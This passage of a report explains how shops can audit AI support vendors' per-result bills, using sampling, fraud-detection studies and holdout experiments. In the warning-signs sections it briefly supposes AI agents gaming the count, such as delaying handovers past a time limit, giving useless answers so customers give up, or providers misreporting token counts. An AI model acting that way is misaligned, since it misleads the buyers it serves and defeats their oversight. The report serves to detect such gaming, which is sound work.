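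It can't just add these up. That would give 58 failures in 400, or 14.5%, which is too high because the shop deliberately checked more of the silent cases. Each group has to count according to its share of the bill:

$$0.6 \times 0.19 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 11.8\%$$

The 95% margin is 2.8 points, compared with 3.2 for a simple random sample with the same error rate. The narrower margin adds only about $50 to the refund. The shop benefits more from learning that nearly all the false charges come from silence, because it then knows which clause to renegotiate.

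Stratifying helps much more when prices differ. In the Sarasota audit, seven of the 15 outpatient claims were wrong, the highest error rate of any group, but the errors came to only $470. Eight of the 20 inpatient rehabilitation claims were wrong, and those errors came to $171,148. A buyer on Zendesk's new plan should likewise spend most of its effort checking customer issues, which cost more than back-office tasks, and calculate the error in dollars.

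### What a clean sample proves

If the shop checks 300 results and all of them are good, the error rate may still not be zero. With a true rate $e$, the chance of drawing 300 good results in a row is $(1-e)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

An error rate of 1% would produce a sample of 300 with no errors about one time in 20, so after a clean sample of that size the shop can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than 1%. On a bill of 20,000 charges, that still allows 200 false ones, though they would cost only $198. Dividing three by the size of a clean sample gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate. A manager who reads 30 transcripts and finds nothing wrong has ruled out only error rates above roughly 10%.

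All of this assumes that the reviewers can recognise a failure. If they read only transcripts, they may find no failures in 300 cases simply because the agent writes convincingly.

### Is it worth it for a dollar?

Medicare can afford to have medical experts examine individual claims. The Sarasota auditors sampled 100 claims from a group averaging about $14,000 each and estimated $12.2 million in overpayments. According to CMS, its efforts to protect Medicare from improper payments returned $14.60 per dollar in the 2024 fiscal year, though that figure covers screening and data analysis as well as audits. A support result, by contrast, is worth 99 cents, and a proper review might cost $3 in staff time.

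Even so, sampling can pay, because the refund applies to the whole bill and the cost only to the sample. With an error rate of 12% on the 20,000 results, the sums look like this:

| Results checked | Lower limit | Refund | Cost at $3 each | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8% | $1,550 | $300 | $1,250 |
| 400 | 9.9% | $1,960 | $1,200 | $760 |
| 1,600 | 11.0% | $2,170 | $4,800 | A loss of $2,630 |

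A bigger sample always raises the expected refund, but quadrupling it only halves the margin of error. For this shop, a sample of around 100 recovers the most after costs. That result depends heavily on the error rate, which the shop doesn't know in advance. At a 5% error rate, a sample of 400 would bring in about $710 in refunds and cost $1,200. A sample that size breaks even at an error rate of about 8%.

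The size of the bill matters just as much. A company with 200,000 results a month could also check 400 of them for $1,200 and recover about $19,600. A shop with 1,000 results pays $990 a month and loses about $119 to false charges at a 12% error rate, so a monthly review of 400 cases would cost far more than it recovered. The shop could instead match its refunds automatically, which costs little once the program is written, and draw one sample a year from all 12,000 results. An AI checker could make reading the cases cheaper if people keep measuring its errors.

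The shop can also gain more than the refund. If the false results continue at the same rate, they cost $2,376 a month, so a vendor that fixes the cause after one review saves the shop about $28,500 over a year. In some of those cases, a customer is still waiting for her $40, which is a much bigger problem for the shop than the 99-cent charge.

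## Can billing data alone show that results are inflated?

Billing data can show that a count is probably wrong and where to look, but it rarely shows the cause. To find that, someone has to open some of the cases. Checking totals and patterns is appealing because it is cheap. Reviewing one support case costs about $3 in a person's time, while a program can add up a year of bills for almost nothing.

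### Doctors with 100-hour weeks

Fang and Gong (2017), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, started from a limit that applies to every doctor, the number of hours in a week. Medicare pays doctors by service code, and many codes imply a length of time. An office visit by a new patient has five codes, from a 10-minute visit at $31 to a 60-minute visit at $146. If $t_j$ is the time that service $j$ takes and $n_j$ is the number a doctor billed, the bills imply a working time of

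$$H = \sum_j n_j\,t_j$$

A doctor who bills for twenty 60-minute visits a day, six days a week, has claimed to work 120 hours that week. Fang and Gong tried to choose low estimates of how long each service takes, and they counted only patients in Medicare's traditional programme, who account for less than a third of an average doctor's services. Even so, 2,292 practitioners billed for more than 100 hours a week in 2012, and 615 of them billed for more than 168, the total number of hours in a week.

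Those practitioners' choice of codes was also suspicious. Compared with their peers, they billed more of the longer services where the extra pay was large, and fewer where it was small.

Fang and Gong did not investigate individual doctors. Their best outside test was a comparison with Medicare's review programme, in which medical professionals check about 50,000 randomly chosen claims a year. If their method works, the codes that flagged doctors use most should be the ones reviewers reject most. The correlation was weak, at 0.13 across 1,621 codes. Fang and Gong call the two methods complementary, because a reviewer looking at a single claim can't see how many hours the same doctor billed in total. That is a reasonable explanation, but bad data would also produce a weak correlation.

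In a published comment, Matsumoto (2020), of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, explained that some of the data on cataract surgery was bad. One practitioner often does the operation and another looks after the patient for the next 90 days. Some of those providing the follow-up care entered 90 as the quantity, meaning days, but Fang and Gong's method counted 90 operations. That turned 1.7 units on Medicare's scale of physician work into about 767. The error may also explain why, in the original study, optometrists were a quarter of the practitioners flagged in 2012 but less than 2% of the comparison sample.

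Matsumoto also found errors in the assumed times, and adjusted for operations that several doctors had each billed for. With all the corrections, the number of practitioners above 100 hours fell from 2,614 to 975. About 150 stayed above 168 hours, but Matsumoto had scaled these figures up from a 5% sample of patients, which adds noise and can push an honest doctor's total over the limit.

In their 2020 reply, Fang and Gong accepted that the public data overcounts some services. They argued that Matsumoto's estimate of the overcount was noisy and biased, and that a regulator with the complete claims wouldn't have the problem. According to the appendix, when they corrected only their own errors in the times, the number flagged for 2012 fell by about 20%, to 1,845, and their other findings held.

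Checking billing data for impossible totals seems useful to someone who knows exactly what each number counts. If the data shows a 170-hour week, a number must be wrong, because a week has only 168 hours. The cause could be a false claim or a data-entry mistake, such as a 90 entered in the wrong field.

### What is impossible for an AI agent?

An AI agent can serve a thousand customers at once, so working hours don't limit how many results it could have produced. A shop has to find limits in its own records instead. An agent can't refund more orders than the shop has sold, resolve more conversations than customers started, or answer anyone while the chat window was down. Fin's terms also rule out an assumed resolution six hours after the customer's last message, because they require 24 hours of silence.

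If a shop finds 900 billed refunds against 300 sales, it should first find out what the 900 entries are. The vendor's export may list every attempt, or one line for each item in an order, which would be the cataract mistake again. A vendor could also pad most bills by 10% without coming near any of these limits, so the shop needs to look at patterns as well.

### Teachers who changed the answers

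Chicago's public schools gave pupils a multiple-choice test every spring, and from 1996 low reading scores could put a school on probation. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers or administrators who had tampered with the results. They had every answer pupils gave from 1993 to 2000 and assigned each class two scores.

One score picks out classes whose marks jumped and then fell back. Let $r_t$ be the class's rank for improvement this year, from 0 to 1, and $r_{t+1}$ the same pupils' rank the year after. Then

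$$\text{SCORE} = r_t^2 + (1 - r_{t+1})^2$$

A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71. If a good teacher gets the class to 0.95 and the pupils make average progress the next year, the class scores 1.15.

The other score measures strange patterns of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to the same run of questions, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

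Either can happen honestly. But in classes unlikely to have cheated, the two scores had very little to do with each other. If they were completely unrelated, the share of classes in the top 5% on both would be

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$$

Jacob and Levitt found more than 1%. From this kind of excess, they estimated that serious cheating occurred in 4–5% of classes each year. The estimate stayed between 3.4% and 5.6% when they changed the cutoffs.

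In 2002 the head of the school system let them test the method on new results. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, describe how the district retested 117 classes a few weeks after the main test, with specially trained staff in charge and the answer sheets under guard. They had to choose the classes without knowing the next year's scores, so they relied on this year's gains and the answer patterns. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year:

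| Why they chose the class | Reading gain on the first test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain and suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gain and normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Random choice (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The mathematics results were similar but less clear. Pupils might have tried less hard because the retest didn't count for them, but that can't explain why only the suspected classes lost so much. The district opened investigations into 29 classes.

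The retest produced much stronger evidence than Fang and Gong had. The district used the patterns to choose which classrooms to retest. Before that, it had chosen the classes with the largest gains, which also included those taught by the best teachers.

The method misses a lot of cheating. Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering some real answer sheets. When they corrected the same six questions for half the class, it caught just over half of the cases. When they scattered the corrections, it caught 34%. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught only 4%. A vendor that overcounts a little in every category would probably be just as hard to spot.

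### Warning signs in an agent's bill

No study has tested the following signals on AI agents, but they apply the same reasoning to a support bill:

| Pattern | How overcounting could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed resolutions rise from 40% to 55% of the bill | The agent gives useless answers and customers leave | More people ask simple questions, such as delivery dates before Christmas, and see no need to reply |
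| Handovers to staff bunch just after the vendor's time limit | The agent delays the handover until the result counts | Staff deal with Friday morning's messages on Monday morning, 72 hours later |
| Billed results and repeat contacts both rise | The vendor bills several times for one unsolved problem | The shop is selling more kettles |
| Billed results jump after the vendor updates its software | The new version claims success too readily, or the vendor loosened its definition | The new version is better, or the shop published new help articles that week |

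A cluster of assumed resolutions at Fin's 24-hour mark isn't evidence of inflation, because the rule records them at that point. The shop can learn more from what people and the agent do around the time limit. With HubSpot's 72-hour limit, very few handovers in hour 71 and a great many in hour 73 would be worth asking about.

The shop should compare rates of repeat contacts. If billed results go from 10,000 to 20,000 and repeat contacts from 1,000 to 2,000, the rate is still 10%, and growth in sales explains the increase. If billed results instead rise to 12,000 and repeat contacts to 1,800, the rate rises to 15%, which growth in sales doesn't explain.

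Jacob and Levitt's idea of pairing two signals also works here. Suppose a shop sorts a year of conversations into 2,000 groups, one for each combination of 40 topics and 50 weeks. It ranks the groups by their share of assumed resolutions and again by their rate of repeat contacts. If the two measures are unrelated, about five groups will be in the top 5% on both by chance. If 30 groups are, that is about 25 more than expected by chance, and the shop should read the conversations in those 30 groups first.

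The weak point is the assumption that the signals are unrelated when nothing is wrong. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt could check this on thousands of ordinary classes. A shop has less to go on, and one badly written returns policy might make customers both give up on the chat and telephone later, with no overcounting by anyone. (The shop would still want to know about it.)

### Using past audits to choose the next ones

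Jacob and Levitt had given equal weight to four measures of strange answers. After the Chicago retests, they found that one of them, pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong, predicted a fall in marks much better than the other three.

Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman (2019) studied clinics in Zambia that were paid according to the services they reported. They trained models on claims that inspectors had already checked, and found that using the models to choose audit targets worked better than choosing them at random.

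A shop can do a simple version with a spreadsheet. If it has reviewed 400 results and found 48 failures, it can count how many involved refunds, weekends or a particular product, then check more results of those kinds next month. With only 48 failures, some of the apparent differences will be due to chance.

A shop that audits only the cases its model flags will never learn what the model misses, so it should also keep auditing a random sample. Complaints are worth following up too. The Chicago retest included four classes that someone had reported anonymously. None would have been selected for retesting based on the data, yet their reading scores fell by 6.8 points, about three times the drop in the randomly chosen classes. Four classes are too few to prove much, but a shop's support staff are likely to notice a bad agent before the problem shows up in the data.

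### When the provider counts the tokens

The closest AI case researchers have studied is billing by the token. The customer sees the text, but the provider reports how many tokens the model used to write it, and the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that charging per token rewards this misreporting and that customers can't detect it. The paper proves that to remove the incentive, a provider must price each token by its number of characters, which the customer can count.

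Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for an outside auditor. The auditor sends the provider one prompt after another. For each reply, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and subtracts the estimate from the reported number. Call the difference $E_i$. The auditor keeps a running score like the one Velasevic and colleagues proposed for success rates, but multiplies it after every reply by

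$$1 + \lambda E_i$$

$\lambda$ sets how fast the score moves. If the test flags any provider whose score passes 20, it wrongly flags an honest one at most 5% of the time. If a provider adds two tokens to every reply and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the score grows by about 10% with each reply and passes 20 after 32 replies. In experiments with several ways of misreporting, the test detected the misreporting within about 70 replies.

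The auditor needs the model's probability of choosing each token. Anyone can get these probabilities for a model with public weights, but for a private model the provider has to share them. Support bills have no equivalent probabilities. A shop could keep a similar score of billed results, but it would have to use its own audits to estimate how many results honest billing would produce, which would be far less precise.

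Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that dishonest providers can defeat audits, including this one, that rely on the provider's own reports. That is a good reason for a shop to take at least one signal from evidence the vendor doesn't control, such as the shop's own telephone log.

### Why a flag should lead to an audit

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Let $b$ be the share of bills that are seriously inflated, $d$ the chance that the test flags an inflated bill, and $f$ the chance that it flags an honest one. The chance that a flagged bill is inflated is

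$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

In Jacob and Levitt's simulations, their method caught about 50% of the teachers who corrected the answers to six questions for half the class, and wrongly flagged 2% of good teachers whose pupils had made the same gains. At these rates, if 5% of classes cheat, about 57% of flagged classes have cheated. That is far too uncertain to justify ending a teacher's career.

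Nobody knows the share for AI vendors. Suppose it is 1%, and 1,000 shops each run a test this good on one monthly bill:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated bills | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Honest bills | 20 | 970 | 990 |

Only five of the 25 flagged bills are inflated, so a shop that accused its vendor because of the flag would be wrong 80% of the time.

The flag is still very useful for choosing which bills to audit, because a flagged bill has a 20% chance of being inflated, compared with 1% for a bill chosen at random. If an audit means reviewing 100 results at $3 each, a shop that audits bills at random will spend about $30,000 for each inflated bill it finds, compared with about $1,500 if it audits only flagged bills.

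Watching more signals produces more false alarms. If a shop checks four unrelated signals every month and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is

$$1 - 0.98^{48} \approx 62\%$$

The shop should therefore expect to investigate an honest vendor now and then, and it will do less damage if it starts by asking what changed that month. It also shouldn't trust an unflagged bill too much. In the table, five of the 975 unflagged bills are inflated, so passing the test lowers the chance that a bill is inflated only from 1% to about 0.5%.

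## Did the agent cause the result it bills for?

A shop can check every line on its bill, find nothing false, and still pay for results it would have had anyway. Some customers who ask the agent about a parcel would have found the tracking page a minute later. To know what the agent is worth, the shop needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same customers without the agent. If $a$ is the share of conversations that end well with the agent, and $h$ the share that would have ended well without it, the agent has added only

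$$a-h$$

although the vendor bills for $a$.

Nobody can observe $h$ directly, because the same customer can't both meet the agent and not meet it. The published support contracts don't account for $h$, so the shop usually can't reclaim these charges. The shop can only negotiate a better price, and it needs an estimate of $h$ to do that.

### eBay switches off its adverts

Advertisers had this problem long before AI vendors did. eBay paid search engines to show its adverts above the ordinary results, and could count the people who clicked on one and then bought something. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) measured the value of those clicks by turning the adverts off.

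In March 2012 eBay stopped advertising on Bing and Yahoo to people who had typed its own name, as in "ebay shoes", but continued advertising on Google for comparison. It kept 99.5% of the clicks, because people used the free link to eBay on the same page. For searches that didn't mention eBay, the company switched off its Google adverts in randomly selected US regions for about two months. Sales there barely changed. Conventional estimates, which relate advertising spending to sales, had put the return at more than 1,600%. The experiment put it at about −63%, though the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

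The conventional estimate failed because people who click on a shop's advert often already mean to buy there. The adverts did bring in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on frequent buyers, whose purchases the adverts didn't affect.

Support agents probably have a milder version of this problem. An agent is most likely to resolve the easiest questions, which customers are also most likely to sort out themselves. We can't infer much about support bills from the size of eBay's loss, because eBay was already famous, while a customer with a cracked kettle does need help.

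### Commission on sales that were coming anyway

In affiliate marketing, a website (the affiliate) sends shoppers to a merchant through a special link and earns a commission if they buy. The link leaves a cookie, a small file in the shopper's browser that the merchant uses to identify which affiliate to credit. Merchants thought this was safe because they owed nothing without a sale, which is much the same reason buyers like paying AI agents per result.

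But a dishonest affiliate doesn't need to invent sales. It only needs to get its cookie onto the computers of people who are about to buy. Edelman and Brandi (2014), in *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing*, describe four ways of doing this:

- Adware on a shopper's computer detects a visit to the merchant and redirects it through the affiliate's link.
- Cookie-stuffing places the cookie when someone merely views a page, without a click.
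- Typosquatting catches people who misspell the merchant's address and forwards them for a commission.
- "Loyalty" software inserts the affiliate's link when a shopper goes straight to the merchant, supposedly to earn the shopper a rebate.

Edelman and Brandi built software that imitated ordinary shoppers, and ran it in early 2012 against all 4,523 merchants on the three largest US affiliate networks. It found at least one of these practices aimed at 2,446 of them. They then compared merchants according to who supervised the affiliates:

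| Supervisor | How the supervisor earns money | Fraud compared with in-house staff |
|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Mostly salary | – |
| Outside specialist | Flat fee, share of spending, or both | Less cookie-stuffing, no clear difference overall |
| Affiliate network | Share of commissions | Less adware, more typosquatting, more fraud overall |

A network had the best information because it could see every affiliate's activity across all its merchants, but it also had the worst incentive. In Edelman and Brandi's example, a network collects 50 cents for every extra dollar a merchant pays in commissions, while a specialist collects 20 cents.

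The finding that the networks were lenient is the stronger one. Their poor record on typosquatting and loyalty software, which their contracts don't explicitly ban, persisted after Edelman and Brandi applied all the controls. Their advantage on adware and cookie-stuffing combined, which the contracts usually ban, was no longer statistically significant. These comparisons are between merchants that chose their own arrangements, though, and the arrangement was unknown for 38% of them. The gaps in the contracts matter to AI buyers because taking credit for a sale that would have happened anyway often broke no explicit rule.

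In the clearest cases, billing for results the agent did not cause was a crime. Shawn Hogan and Brian Dunning, eBay's two highest-paid affiliates, both pleaded guilty to wire fraud over cookie-stuffing. Hogan ran an advertising network whose code made visitors' browsers contact eBay invisibly and pick up his cookie. eBay paid him more than $15 million in 2006 and 2007, according to the indictment. He told the FBI that he stuffed only one cookie per internet address, which defeated an investigator who tested the same computer repeatedly. A judge sentenced him to five months in prison and a $25,000 fine, according to MarTech's *Top eBay Affiliate Sentenced To 5 Months In Prison For Wire Fraud*.

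Dunning hid his code in free gadgets that people installed on their own websites, such as a map of a page's visitors. He received 15 months in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Laguna Niguel Man Receives Fifteen-Month Prison Term For Defrauding eBay* puts his company's commissions over the period at about $5.2 million, but the two sides agreed for sentencing that only $200,000 to $400,000 of this, or 4% to 8%, came from the scheme. Edelman and Brandi count everything eBay paid the two men, about $21 million, as eBay's loss. The lower figure was negotiated, and even though Dunning confessed, the share of sales he hadn't caused remained a guess because nobody had a comparison group to measure it.

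### Utah's preschool forecast

A social impact bond is a contract in which private investors pay for a public service and the government repays them, with a return, if the service achieves an agreed result. Starting in 2013, the bank Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker put up $7 million for preschool places for children from low-income families in Utah. They would be repaid for each child who didn't need special education later.

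In *Investing in Our Future*, Dubno, Innocenti and Terpstra, who helped to run or evaluate the project, explain the payment rule. Every child took a vocabulary test on entry, and those who scored in roughly the lowest 3% by national standards formed a high-risk group. For each year from kindergarten to sixth grade that a child in this group did not use special education, the investors earned 95% of the extra sum Utah pays schools for a special-education pupil. For the first group of children that sum was $2,607, so the investors earned about $2,477 per child for each such year.

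The payment rule credits the preschool for every high-risk child who stays out of special education. The planners had assumed that, without the preschool, 95% of the group would be at risk of failing at school and being referred for assessment. After the first year, only one of 110 high-risk children needed special education. Goldman received about $260,000, according to Spencer (2018) in *Wall Street sees preschool as an investment opportunity when local governments don't*.

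The forecast rested on an earlier local study. Crim, the head of United Way of Salt Lake, the charity that managed the project, defended it by pointing out that the test had flagged 238 children who went on to attend the preschool, and only 11 of them had used special education by third grade. The preschool may have kept the other 227 out of special education, or the test may have flagged many children who were never going to need it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because all 238 children attended. The second is easy to believe, because the test measures English vocabulary and pupils in the district speak close to 200 languages at home.

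Critics quoted in the New York Times thought the claimed effect was impossible. Centre for Public Impact's *Social impact bonds for early childhood education in Utah* reports their argument that preschool can cut the need for special education by at most 50%. If that limit is right and one child needed special education after preschool, at most about two would have needed it without preschool. The programme would then have prevented about one case, but investors were paid for 109. An estimate based on one child is unreliable, and placements rise in later grades, but the gap between one and 109 gives some idea of how much payment can depend on an unmeasured $h$.

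Crim replied that local and national experts had vetted the method, and that no method would satisfy everyone. Later data support neither side fully. Dubno and colleagues found that the high-risk children used special education less than Utah's low-income children in general up to second grade, and at similar rates after that. Since the high-risk children started further behind, similar rates might still be an achievement. Dubno and colleagues also cite a study of other children with very low language scores, 74% of whom were in special education at some point in grades two to four. If that figure applied to Utah, the preschool kept many children out of special education, but about a quarter of the high-risk group would have stayed out without it, and the investors were paid for those children too.

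Utah capped the investors' return at a little over 7%. For two of the groups, the payments reached the cap before the children finished sixth grade, and then stopped. A buyer who can't measure $h$ can use the same kind of cap to protect against a bad forecast.

According to Dubno and colleagues, the state couldn't identify children who hadn't attended preschool, so it couldn't build a comparison group from its records. Other such contracts often require a randomised trial, as *Standards of Evidence for Conducting and Reporting Economic Evaluations in Prevention Science* explains. Utah's project served children from a waiting list. If there were more children than places, assigning the places by lottery would have created a comparison group.

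### Keeping some customers away from the agent

A shop that uses an AI agent can run such a lottery every day. It randomly keeps a small share of cases away from the agent, and these form a holdout group. Suppose that 60% of the cases given to the agent need no staff, and that 25% of the holdout cases need none either, because customers find the answer on the website or give up. The agent has added 35 percentage points. If the vendor charges $0.99 for each of the 60, the shop's price per added result is

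$$\$0.99 \times \frac{a}{a-h} = \$0.99 \times \frac{60}{35} \approx \$1.70$$

That may still be a bargain. If a member of staff costs $6 per case, the shop should keep the agent. But suppose the shop then rewrites its help pages, and $h$ rises to 50% while $a$ stays at 60%. The invoice stays the same, but each added result now costs $5.94.

The shop's lottery should assign each customer to a group, rather than each conversation, so that someone who writes twice gets the same treatment both times. The shop should count everyone it assigned to the agent, including those who immediately asked for a person. Because a customer who gives up also "needs no staff", an agent could look successful just by wearing people down, so the shop should also compare repeat contacts or survey answers in the two groups.

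The shop also has to decide what the holdout customers get instead of the agent. Comparing the agent with having customers wait for staff shows whether to automate at all. If the shop already owns a simple chatbot, the holdout group should get that, since the shop would use it if it cancelled the contract.

With 10,000 conversations a month and a 5% holdout, the margin of error on the 35 points is about four points, so the price per added result is between $1.53 and $1.91. That is precise enough for a negotiation. The 500 holdout customers create about 175 extra cases for staff, which cost $1,050, but the shop saves about $297 in fees on those customers, so the test costs roughly $750. Running it for one month a year would be enough for many shops.

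### When a holdout won't work

A shop with 300 conversations a month would have 15 people in a 5% holdout and a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. A company that hires a coding agent to move one database has no other cases to hold out. In some work, such as screening messages for medical emergencies, withholding a useful agent from people at random would be wrong. Even a large holdout gives a misleading comparison if the agent changes conditions for everyone. When the agent takes 95% of the cases, staff have time to answer the other 5% quickly, so those customers get better service than they would in a shop with no agent.

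A staggered launch is sometimes a good substitute. The shop first switches the agent on in a few randomly chosen regions or product lines and compares them with the rest. eBay ran a similar test when it switched its adverts off by region.

Otherwise the two sides can agree on a baseline before the agent starts. Medicare's WISeR contracts do this by deducting the share of claims that Medicare was already refusing. The obvious baseline is last month's performance, but comparing before with after is risky because companies tend to buy help when things are going badly. If a measure averages $\mu$ and stood at $x$ last month, its expected value next month with no intervention is

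$$\mu + \rho\,(x-\mu)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between one month and the next. Say the share of cases needing no staff averages 25%, drops to 20% in a terrible month, and $\rho$ is 0.3. The shop should expect 23.5% next month if it does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A vendor hired after the terrible month would get credit for 3.5 points of ordinary luck, or 350 results in 10,000. Averaging the baseline over a year removes most of the problem.

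Firms that insulate buildings or replace boilers for a share of the savings face a similar problem, since nobody can meter energy that a building didn't use. Many of their contracts follow the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol, which compares actual use with a baseline adjusted to current conditions. Suppose a school used 1,000 units of energy in a cold year and, judging by its past bills, would have used 900 in a mild one. If it uses 720 in a mild year after the work, the work saved 180 of the 280 units, and the milder weather accounts for the other 100.

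For a support agent, the mix of questions plays the part of the weather. Imagine that before the agent arrived, 40% of delivery questions and 10% of refund requests needed no staff. With equal numbers of each, the baseline is 25%. In December, when 70% of messages are about deliveries, it rises to

$$0.7 \times 40\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 31\%$$

so an agent that reaches 60% has added 29 points. The weakness is that an adjustment covers only what somebody thought to record, and baselines age. Two years on, the shop will have new products and better help pages, and the old figures will say little about how it would manage without the agent.

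### Two invoices for one refund

For the kettle refund, one vendor's agent might chat with the customer and collect a photo, an employee might approve the refund, and another vendor's agent might issue it. Contracts already differ on whether a vendor can bill when its agent hands a case to staff. With two vendors, both can charge for the same $40 refund without either one lying.

In affiliate marketing, too, merchants that belong to two programmes can owe two commissions on one purchase. They could filter out the duplicates, but Edelman, in *Reactivation Violations by Wildfire Shopping Extensions*, sees little evidence that they do. A shop with two AI vendors should match their lists of claimed orders by order number, and its contracts should say which vendor gets paid when both claim the same order. Lou Blatt, a software executive quoted by TechTarget, advises buyers to agree on outcomes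 before signing.

Asking what each agent caused doesn't automatically settle the split. If the refund needs both agents, it wouldn't have happened without either one, so each can claim the whole of it. A shop could find out more by randomly assigning customers to four groups:

| Agents in use | Cases that need no staff |
|---|---|
| Neither | 25% |
| Chat agent only | 45% |
| Refund agent only | 30% |
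| Both | 60% |

In this invented example, the chat agent adds 20 points by itself and 30 when the refund agent is already in use. The refund agent adds 5 points by itself and 15 when the chat agent is already in use. Averaging each pair credits the chat agent with 25 points and the refund agent with 10, for a total of 35. Game theorists call this split the Shapley value. Few shops will want to run four groups, but a large buyer could run them once and use the proportions to set prices.

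When the agent and staff share the work, the shop can measure staff time instead. If staff average nine minutes per case in the holdout group and four in the group with the agent, the agent saves five minutes per case, no matter who closed it.

### The case for crude attribution

Vendors can reasonably reply that buyers know some results would have happened anyway and accept it, because a simple count is cheap and makes the bill predictable. A shop that knows $h$ is 25% can treat $0.99 as a price of $1.70 and decide whether it's worth paying. Billing on added results alone would also make the bill depend on noise in the holdout. With the 5% group above, chance alone could move the vendor's income by about 11% in either direction. The vendor would also lose money whenever the shop improved its own website. Counterfactuals are rarely simple, and the analyst Craig Durr told TechTarget that outcome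 pricing needs simple work on which both sides can agree.

So a holdout is more useful for setting the price at renewal than for calculating each month's invoice. But the vendors' argument is weaker if $h$ can change without the buyer noticing, and a vendor can change it. For example, the vendor might make the chat window open by itself on the order-tracking page and tell customers their parcel arrives tomorrow, seconds before they would have read it there. The number of billed results would rise, and every result would be real. If billed results jump but the staff's workload doesn't fall, the shop should run the holdout again before it pays the higher bill for another year.

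## Who should do the checking, and who should pay the checker?

A shop can match refunds to its own payment records without anyone's help. Other checks need a person to judge whether an answer solved a problem, and the two sides may not accept each other's judgment. Every candidate for that job either lacks some of the evidence or has something to gain:

| Checker | What it can see | What it gains from the answer |
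|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Transcripts and activity records for all its customers | A fee for every result it passes |
| Buyer | Its own payments, orders and phone calls | A smaller bill for every result it rejects |
| Firm hired by the vendor | What the vendor shows it | Repeat business if the vendor likes the report |
| Firm hired by the buyer | The buyer's records, and what the contract makes the vendor hand over | Repeat business if it finds refunds, or a share of them |
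| Industry body | Vendors' systems, if vendors agree to open them | Nothing per result, though its members may favour one side |
| Public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Nothing per result, unless it is also the buyer |

Hiring an outside firm doesn't remove the conflict of interest if one side can replace the firm after an unwelcome report. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from an experiment with pollution auditors.

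### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began to require a yearly audit from factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The regulator could decertify auditors for false reports, and no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

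Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in and around the state's two largest cities. For 233 plants chosen at random, they changed the following:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central pool.
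- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that they might.

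Auditors hired by the plants put 73% of their dust readings in a narrow band just below the legal limit, where the engineers found only 19%. The engineers found 59% of dust readings above the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. Across all pollutants, the hired auditors reported 29 percentage points more readings within the limit than the engineers found. For the assigned auditors, that gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Some false reporting continued, since assigned auditors put 39% of dust readings just under the limit, where the engineers found 14%.

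Better auditors can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. The size is uncertain, because capping a few extreme readings lowers the 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It usually threatened closure or cut off power when a plant exceeded the limit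 tenfold, but rarely when a plant was only slightly over. An accurate audit of an AI vendor's bill would probably also do little to reduce small errors if the buyer never acted on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a side payment from the plant. Auditors known for leniency would still win business if they weren't assigned at random.

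They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that it brought benefits of $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the result was obvious because the old system was so weak, and that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small public works. The criticism is fair, but the baseline in AI support is even weaker, because the published contracts let the vendor do the counting and require no outside auditor. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software to choose the auditor so that officials can't.

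### An industry body that picks the auditors

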